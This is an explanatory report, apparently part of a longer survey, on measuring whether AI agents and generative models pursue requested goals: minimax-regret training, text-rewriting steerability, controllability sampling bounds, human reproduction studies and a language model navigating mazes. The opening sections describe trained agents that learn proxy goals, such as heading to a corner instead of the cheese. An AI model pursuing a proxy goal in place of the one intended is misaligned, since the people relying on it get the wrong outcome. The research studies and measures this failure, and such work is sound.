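The alternative is to train the mouse to minimize its maximum regret, where regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible in a given maze. An adversary looks for the mazes where regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum also gets an average return within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

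This proof is also short. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, with zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum has regret of at most ε in its worst maze, so its average regret is at most ε on any mix of mazes. The corner-seeking mouse passed on average with a 2% tolerance, but it now fails with the same tolerance because its largest regret is 100 points.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the converse is also true. A policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must have a maximum regret of at most ε. The guarantee therefore nearly restates the objective, and the hard part is finding a policy that meets it. The adversary must be able to produce the distinguishing mazes, and the reward in them must reflect the true goal. If the agent can't see everything relevant, as with the parcel behind one of two identical doors, some regret is unavoidable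 and the guarantee weakens.

A goal-conditioned agent could fail similarly by ignoring its goal input. If the scene nearly always reveals which task the operator wants, ignoring the instruction barely lowers average success. This may be why one robot model in *LIBERO-PRO* made almost the same movements when its instruction was replaced with "xxx". A developer could apply the theorem by treating each goal-environment pair as one maze, so the adversary also searches over instructions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this.

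### Training with rare distinguishing mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | go to the top left corner |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese |
| Keys and chests | open chests, using one key for each | collect keys as well, even more than the chests require |

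The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the agents were then tested on distinguishing mazes. The average-based method drew random mazes with the chosen share throughout training. Both regret-based methods stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also made small random changes to the stored mazes.

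In the corner environment with 1% distinguishing mazes, average-based training produced mice that went to the corner, while every regret-based method produced mice that went to the cheese. Average-based training needed about 10% distinguishing mazes to learn the true goal in the corner and keys-and-chests environments, but only about 1% in the dish environment. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well in ordinary mazes and reached the corner or the dish in the distinguishing ones.

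These thresholds depend on how noticeable the proxy is. In the dish environment, the agent's input gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each position once, even average-based training was fairly robust when there were few distinguishing mazes.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because it also had to run the agent on mazes just to evaluate them. Training for longer helps the average-based method a little. With 0.1% distinguishing mazes in the dish environment, it gradually learned the true goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

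### Where regret-based training failed

Every regret-based method did worse as distinguishing mazes became rarer, and most eventually learned the proxy goal. The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst maze, but these adversaries mostly relied on one being generated at random. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could add walls or move the mouse but could not move the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that moved the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL learned the true goal even with no distinguishing mazes in the original mix.

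The practical version of the adversary had a different weakness in the keys and chests environment. It estimated the best possible return in each maze by the best return the agent had achieved there so far. Chests are scarce in distinguishing mazes and a high return rarely happens by chance, so this estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked the mazes that mattered. ACCEL then did worse than average-based training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also computed the exact best return by solving each maze. With it, ACCEL did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes they tested. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and proposes a new estimate that does better, especially in large environments.

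Good averages also hid some remaining failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice in one maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some mice reached it almost everywhere but failed when it was in particular positions.

### Why worst-case return can reward the wrong goal

Training for the highest worst-case return can't replace training for the lowest maximum regret when the cheese may be walled off, which has the same effect as the bricked-up rooms. Every mouse then has a worst-case success rate of zero, so the corner-seeking mouse does as well as any other by that measure, even though its maximum regret is still 100 points.

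Removing impossible mazes first, as Rutherford and colleagues did for their tail averages, solves only part of the problem. Suppose slower success earns less, and the best possible return is 0.6 in the longest maze and 0.9 in a short one. In the short maze, a mouse could visit the corner before fetching the cheese and earn 0.6. Its worst-case return would still be the highest possible, so maximizing that return would give it no reason to stop making the detour. Its regret in the short maze would be 0.3.

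Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this objective by having the adversary look for low returns instead of high regret. In the corner environment, for most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they rarely earned a reward to learn from.

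## Measurements on language and image models

To test whether a model's text or image meets a goal, researchers must first define what counts as close to the goal. Some score measurable attributes of a text, such as its length. Others ask people to reproduce an image or headline that the model has already made. Both kinds of test show that models often fail to produce the requested output even when they are capable of it.

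All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do much better, as they have on IFBench.

### A goal space made of text attributes

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested models on rewriting. They described every text by four attributes and scaled each one from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | How they measured it | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
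|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from the length of words and sentences | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of words | how long a passage runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

These ranges cover the middle 95% of 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses. A goal is a point in this four-dimensional space. A step of 0.1 in reading difficulty is about one school grade.

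Chang and colleagues sampled goals uniformly to give rare and common requests equal weight. Requests taken from chat logs would mostly be common ones, since people often want a text to be longer and more formal, for example, but seldom shorter and more formal. They chose 64 source texts spread over the space and drew 32 goals for each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changes three of the four attributes, chosen at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 and keeps the fourth the same. A template turns the goal into an instruction, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The scoring uses the same coarse steps because a word like "slightly" doesn't specify an exact number.

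The 2,048 results come from only 64 texts, so they carry less information than 2,048 independent requests would. If a tenth of the variance lies between texts, they are equivalent to about 500 independent requests.

### Wrong distance and wrong direction

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewritten text. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

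side effects = error at right angles to that direction / size of the actual change

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same. The model raises difficulty by 0.2 and formality by 0.15. The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.15²), or 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, since difficulty rose by only half the requested amount. The side-effect score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

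The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 (April 2025). Llama-3.3-70B (late 2024) had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level of each attribute. A program that returned every text unchanged would also beat random levels, with an error of roughly 0.7, so Llama removed only about a third of the distance to the goal. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429.

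Larger models came closer to making changes of the requested size. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved. The lowest median side effect for any model was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B, so its typical rewrite moved at an angle of about 46 degrees to the requested direction.

The name "side effects" is slightly misleading, because the score also penalises uneven compliance. If a user asks for two attributes to rise by 0.4 each, and the model raises one by 0.4 and leaves the other unchanged, the side-effect score is 0.71, even though nothing the user wanted to keep has changed. Most of the requests involved three attributes, so some of the 0.718 probably comes from carrying out only part of a request.

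Chang and colleagues also found true side effects. On requests that changed reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder. A smaller Llama model that they had trained for the task made one news article harder to read while making it less formal. It added adverbs and interjections, such as "totally", which lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although the user hadn't asked for a harder text.

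### Changes that usually go together

Texts that are hard to read are often formal. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the requested changes in reading difficulty and formality were in the same direction, and 0.535 when they were in opposite directions. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek model had similar gaps. The two formulas don't require the attributes to move together, since a writer can make a text formal but easy by using many nouns in short sentences.

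An average over real requests would partly hide this weakness. If we treat the two medians as averages, the error is about 0.47 for an even mix of the two kinds of request and about 0.42 when 90% of requests are the common kind.

Chang and colleagues also compared their uniform sample of source texts with an ordinary random sample, which gave only slightly worse scores. This suggests that the choice of texts has little effect on the scores. However, both versions drew the requested changes uniformly, so the comparison can't show what the scores would be for the requests that users typically make.

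They then tried to reduce the errors by training Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each training request changed one of them. On new texts with the same kind of request, the mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the earlier figure was low partly because the untrained model had returned the text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests, which causes no side effects. After training, it never returned a text unchanged.

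Requests for two changes at once were a new combination for the trained model. Its mean side-effect scores on them were:

| | Same direction | Opposite directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.216 | 0.330 | 0.114 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.238 | 0.341 | 0.103 |
| After training | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.005 |

The gap between matching and opposite changes narrowed mainly because the model got worse at matching changes, the easier requests. Its score worsened by 0.106 on those and improved by only 0.013 on opposite changes. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model learned to control the two attributes more independently, but the gap alone doesn't show the decline on matching changes.

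### Sampling what prompts can produce

A large steering error doesn't show whether the right output was out of reach or whether the model failed to produce it on request. GenCtrl, the toolkit from Apple that Cheng and colleagues built, measures the first of these separately. The tester chooses a source of starting points, such as opening lines of a conversation, and a source of inputs, such as requests for a level of formality. A program scores each output, and the tester divides the range of scores into N bins. The algorithm then works as follows:

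1. Draw a random starting point.
2. Send m random inputs from that point and record every bin in which an output lands. These bins are the estimated reachable set.
3. Repeat for k starting points.
4. Keep only the bins that appear in all k reachable sets. These form the estimated controllable set.

The first of two theorems gives the number of inputs:

m ≥ ln(N/δ_R) / ln(1/(1−p)), and at least N

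With this many random inputs, the tester can be confident at level 1−δ_R of finding every bin that a random input hits with probability at least p. The formula is the same as the one for failing goals, except that the accepted risk is divided among the N bins.

The second theorem gives the number of starting points:

k ≥ ln(1/(ε × δ_C)) / ln(1/(1−α))

Here α is again the share of starting points the claim need not cover, ε is a tolerance for bins the method wrongly includes, and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding that tolerance.

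With 20 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the first formula gives 194 inputs per starting point. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the second gives 57 starting points, so the test needs 11,058 samples. Its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 90%. Raising that to 95% takes about 13,200 samples if the tester divides the risk well between the two steps, which the toolkit does automatically.

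In the second result, with 20 bins, if the samples would find a given bin from fewer than 90% of starting points, the chance that they find it from all 57 is below 0.9^57, or about 0.25%. The chance that any such bin among the 20 is found from all 57 is therefore at most 5%.

A bin that drops out may still meet the 90% standard. An outcome reachable from 95% of starting points meets it, but has only about a 5% chance of appearing in all 57 reachable sets. Cheng and colleagues' claim that the method has no false negatives is true only of outcomes reachable from every starting point. To find which outcomes meet the 90% standard, a tester should count how many of the 57 starting points reached each bin.

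The samples also pick up outcomes rarer than p. A bin that random inputs hit 4% of the time will almost certainly be hit at least once in 194 tries. So p limits what the test might overlook, but outcomes rarer than p can still count as reachable.

The formulas require no knowledge of how the model works, so they can require more samples than necessary. In a check with Gemma3-4B, the first formula required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough. The number of samples needed rises steeply when a tester wants to control several attributes together. Ten bins for each of Chang and colleagues' four attributes make 10,000 combinations. If inputs produce all of them equally often, p can't be higher than 1 in 10,000, and the formula requires about 161,000 inputs from every starting point. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a few broad bins instead, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

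They also state that a guarantee doesn't transfer to a new source of inputs, a new source of starting points or a new way of scoring. For instance, adding worked examples to the prompt creates a new set of inputs, so the tester has to draw all the samples again.

### Full coverage and poor response

The formality experiment shows how much the inputs matter. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models from 2025 for replies at levels of formality from 0 to 100%. After each reply, they told the model its score and whether it had been too formal or too informal. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

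Full coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate response, as with the robot whose room numbers were off by two. An operator could correct for that offset, but not for a robot that drives to one of ten rooms at random. All ten rooms belong to the second robot's controllable set, but its success rate is 10%.

Cheng and colleagues asked two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, for images with a given colour saturation. Both produced the full range of saturations, but the correlation between the requested and actual values was below 0.1, so an operator would have no practical way to choose the saturation.

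Larger models covered more of the formality scale without becoming much more accurate. Among Qwen3 models prompted without examples, coverage kept growing up to the largest one tested, with 14 billion parameters, while accuracy levelled off at around 4 billion. The largest model still missed the requested level by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for choosing a level at random.

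SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite mismatch. It gave an odd or even number on request with high accuracy, but its controllable set didn't include both. A single starting point from which the model never produces an odd number removes odd numbers from the set but barely lowers the average accuracy.

Results for one attribute didn't predict results for another. With five examples, Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale but only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length. In that task, it often wrote stock sentences about a cat on a mat. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the word-length range but didn't cover both outcomes in the odd-or-even task.

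### Asking people to copy the model's own outputs

Both of these methods need a formula or a program to score the output. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, used human judgement instead and took the goals from the model itself. They generated an image from a random caption, showed a volunteer the image but not the caption, and asked the volunteer to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The goal was known to be possible because the model had just made the image.

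They justify this design by dividing a user's disappointment into two gaps:

total shortfall = (best conceivable output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user gets)

The second gap is the regret of the user and model together, measured against the best output the model can produce. If the goal is one of the model's outputs, the first gap is zero, so the whole shortfall comes from steering.

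The main study used ten image models released between 2022 and 2024, from DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its 277 participants attempted 554 goal images, with five prompts for each. Other people rated the results. They were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts (very dissatisfied with 27%) and very satisfied with 10%.

Poor descriptions were only part of the cause, because the model often drew something other than what the volunteer had described. Raters also compared each volunteer's first prompt with the goal image and the image that the prompt had produced. In 54% of cases, they thought the prompt described the goal better.

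Taking goals from a model's outputs leaves out everything the model never produces, just as taking them from recorded robot runs leaves out whatever the robot never did. It also tests each model on different goals. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that could make only one image would get a perfect score. They demonstrated the problem by restricting the random seeds that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 could use. The seed is the number that sets the random part of an image. With fewer seeds, people came closer to their goals, but the model could match fewer of the images that other models had made. Differences between models in the main study may therefore partly reflect how varied or complicated their goal images were.

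The volunteers didn't know which seed would give them the image they wanted, just as people don't in ordinary use. This doesn't seem to have made the task unfair, because the results didn't change significantly when Vafa and colleagues let people choose seeds as well as prompts.

A smaller study applied the method to five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style, and 62 volunteers tried to get the model to produce the same wording again, for 118 headlines in total. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. The volunteers could not use any word that appeared only in the target headline, which stopped them from dictating it. Real users face no such rule, so they would probably do better than 17%.

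### What further attempts add

Volunteers in the image study could change their request after each failure, but they mostly didn't home in on what they wanted. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon-flash. For headlines, it was indistinguishable from 50%.

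People did better when judged by their best attempt instead of their last. The best image scored 23% higher than the first on an automatic measure of similarity to the goal. But the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if the changes are random. To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each volunteer's first prompt and asked it to write variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. These blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many attempts as the volunteers had, and 87% with 20 attempts.

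Repeated sampling also helped in the text-rewriting test. When Chang and colleagues took the best of four attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, the median steering error was 0.404, lower than for a single attempt by any model, including GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, reduced the error by only 0.031 at most. The method also needs a program that is given the exact goal and can pick the closest attempt, because otherwise a user would have to read them all.

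Detailed prompts helped less. Adding specific editing instructions and removing a sentence that told the model to change nothing else reduced Llama-3.1-8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but the model's side effects remained severe with every style of prompt.

Feedback sometimes failed even when it was exact. In one of Cheng and colleagues' conversations, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31% formality. Four replies in a row scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, although each new message told the model that it had been too formal and by how much. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with five examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the feedback was more useful.

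Changing how users give input can help more than giving them extra tries. Vafa and colleagues had users write only the first prompt. The model then repeatedly offered two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current image. Another version used reinforcement learning to decide how different the variations should be at each step. The study compared the methods using 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The table gives the share of attempts in which the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

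| How people steered | Images from ordinary captions | Patterns of tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing between variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing between trained variations | 74.2% | 70.7% |

Trained variations raised average similarity by more than twice as much as rewriting prompts did. The same automatic similarity measure guided the training and scored the results, which may somewhat favour the trained version, although real people made the choices in the final test. The robot arm that mistook a mushroom for a hammer also needed a different kind of command.

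### A language model in a maze

Language models also act as agents, and a maze lets a tester vary the goal's difficulty precisely. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a text map of a square grid showing its own position, the walls and the goal, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide, with six levels of wall density, from open floors to full mazes. For each combination of width and density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten random grids. An attempt failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route.

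The model became less reliable as the grids became harder. Averaged over wall densities, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route on the smallest grids, 84.1% on grids 11 cells wide and 78.7% on the largest. Averaged over grid sizes, the share fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues also calculated success rates but found that they added little information.

An agent that chooses single moves modestly less well can succeed much less often. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away, the agent has at most 30 moves, and each wrong move takes it one step further from the goal. If errors are independent, an agent that chooses correctly 97.3% of the time almost always reaches the goal. At 78.7% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 66.6% only about 4%. Real errors tend to cluster in a few bad runs, so success is more common than this calculation predicts.

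Across 300 pairs of grids, Arghal and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's success or the quality of its moves when they rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. For this task, it therefore makes sense to stratify the score by grid size and wall density, and a tester can safely pool the different orientations.

An irrelevant object had more effect. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This resembles the behaviour of the simulated agents that collected more keys than they needed, but the cause may be simpler, since the instructions explained keys and doors at length even when the grid had no door.

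In another maze, with two equally short routes, the model took the route with a useless key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key lowered success, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

To find out why GPT-OSS-20B made wrong moves, they also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, then checked each wrong move against the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than from ignoring the goal. Some of these moves must have been right on the reconstructed map by chance, because there are only four possible moves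 and often two are equally good.

The agent could see every cell in all of these grids. When Arghal and colleagues hid the cells the agent had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, made the same mistakes in informal tests, except that it did not run into walls. The researchers left grids with hidden cells out of the main study because they could not tell a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal.
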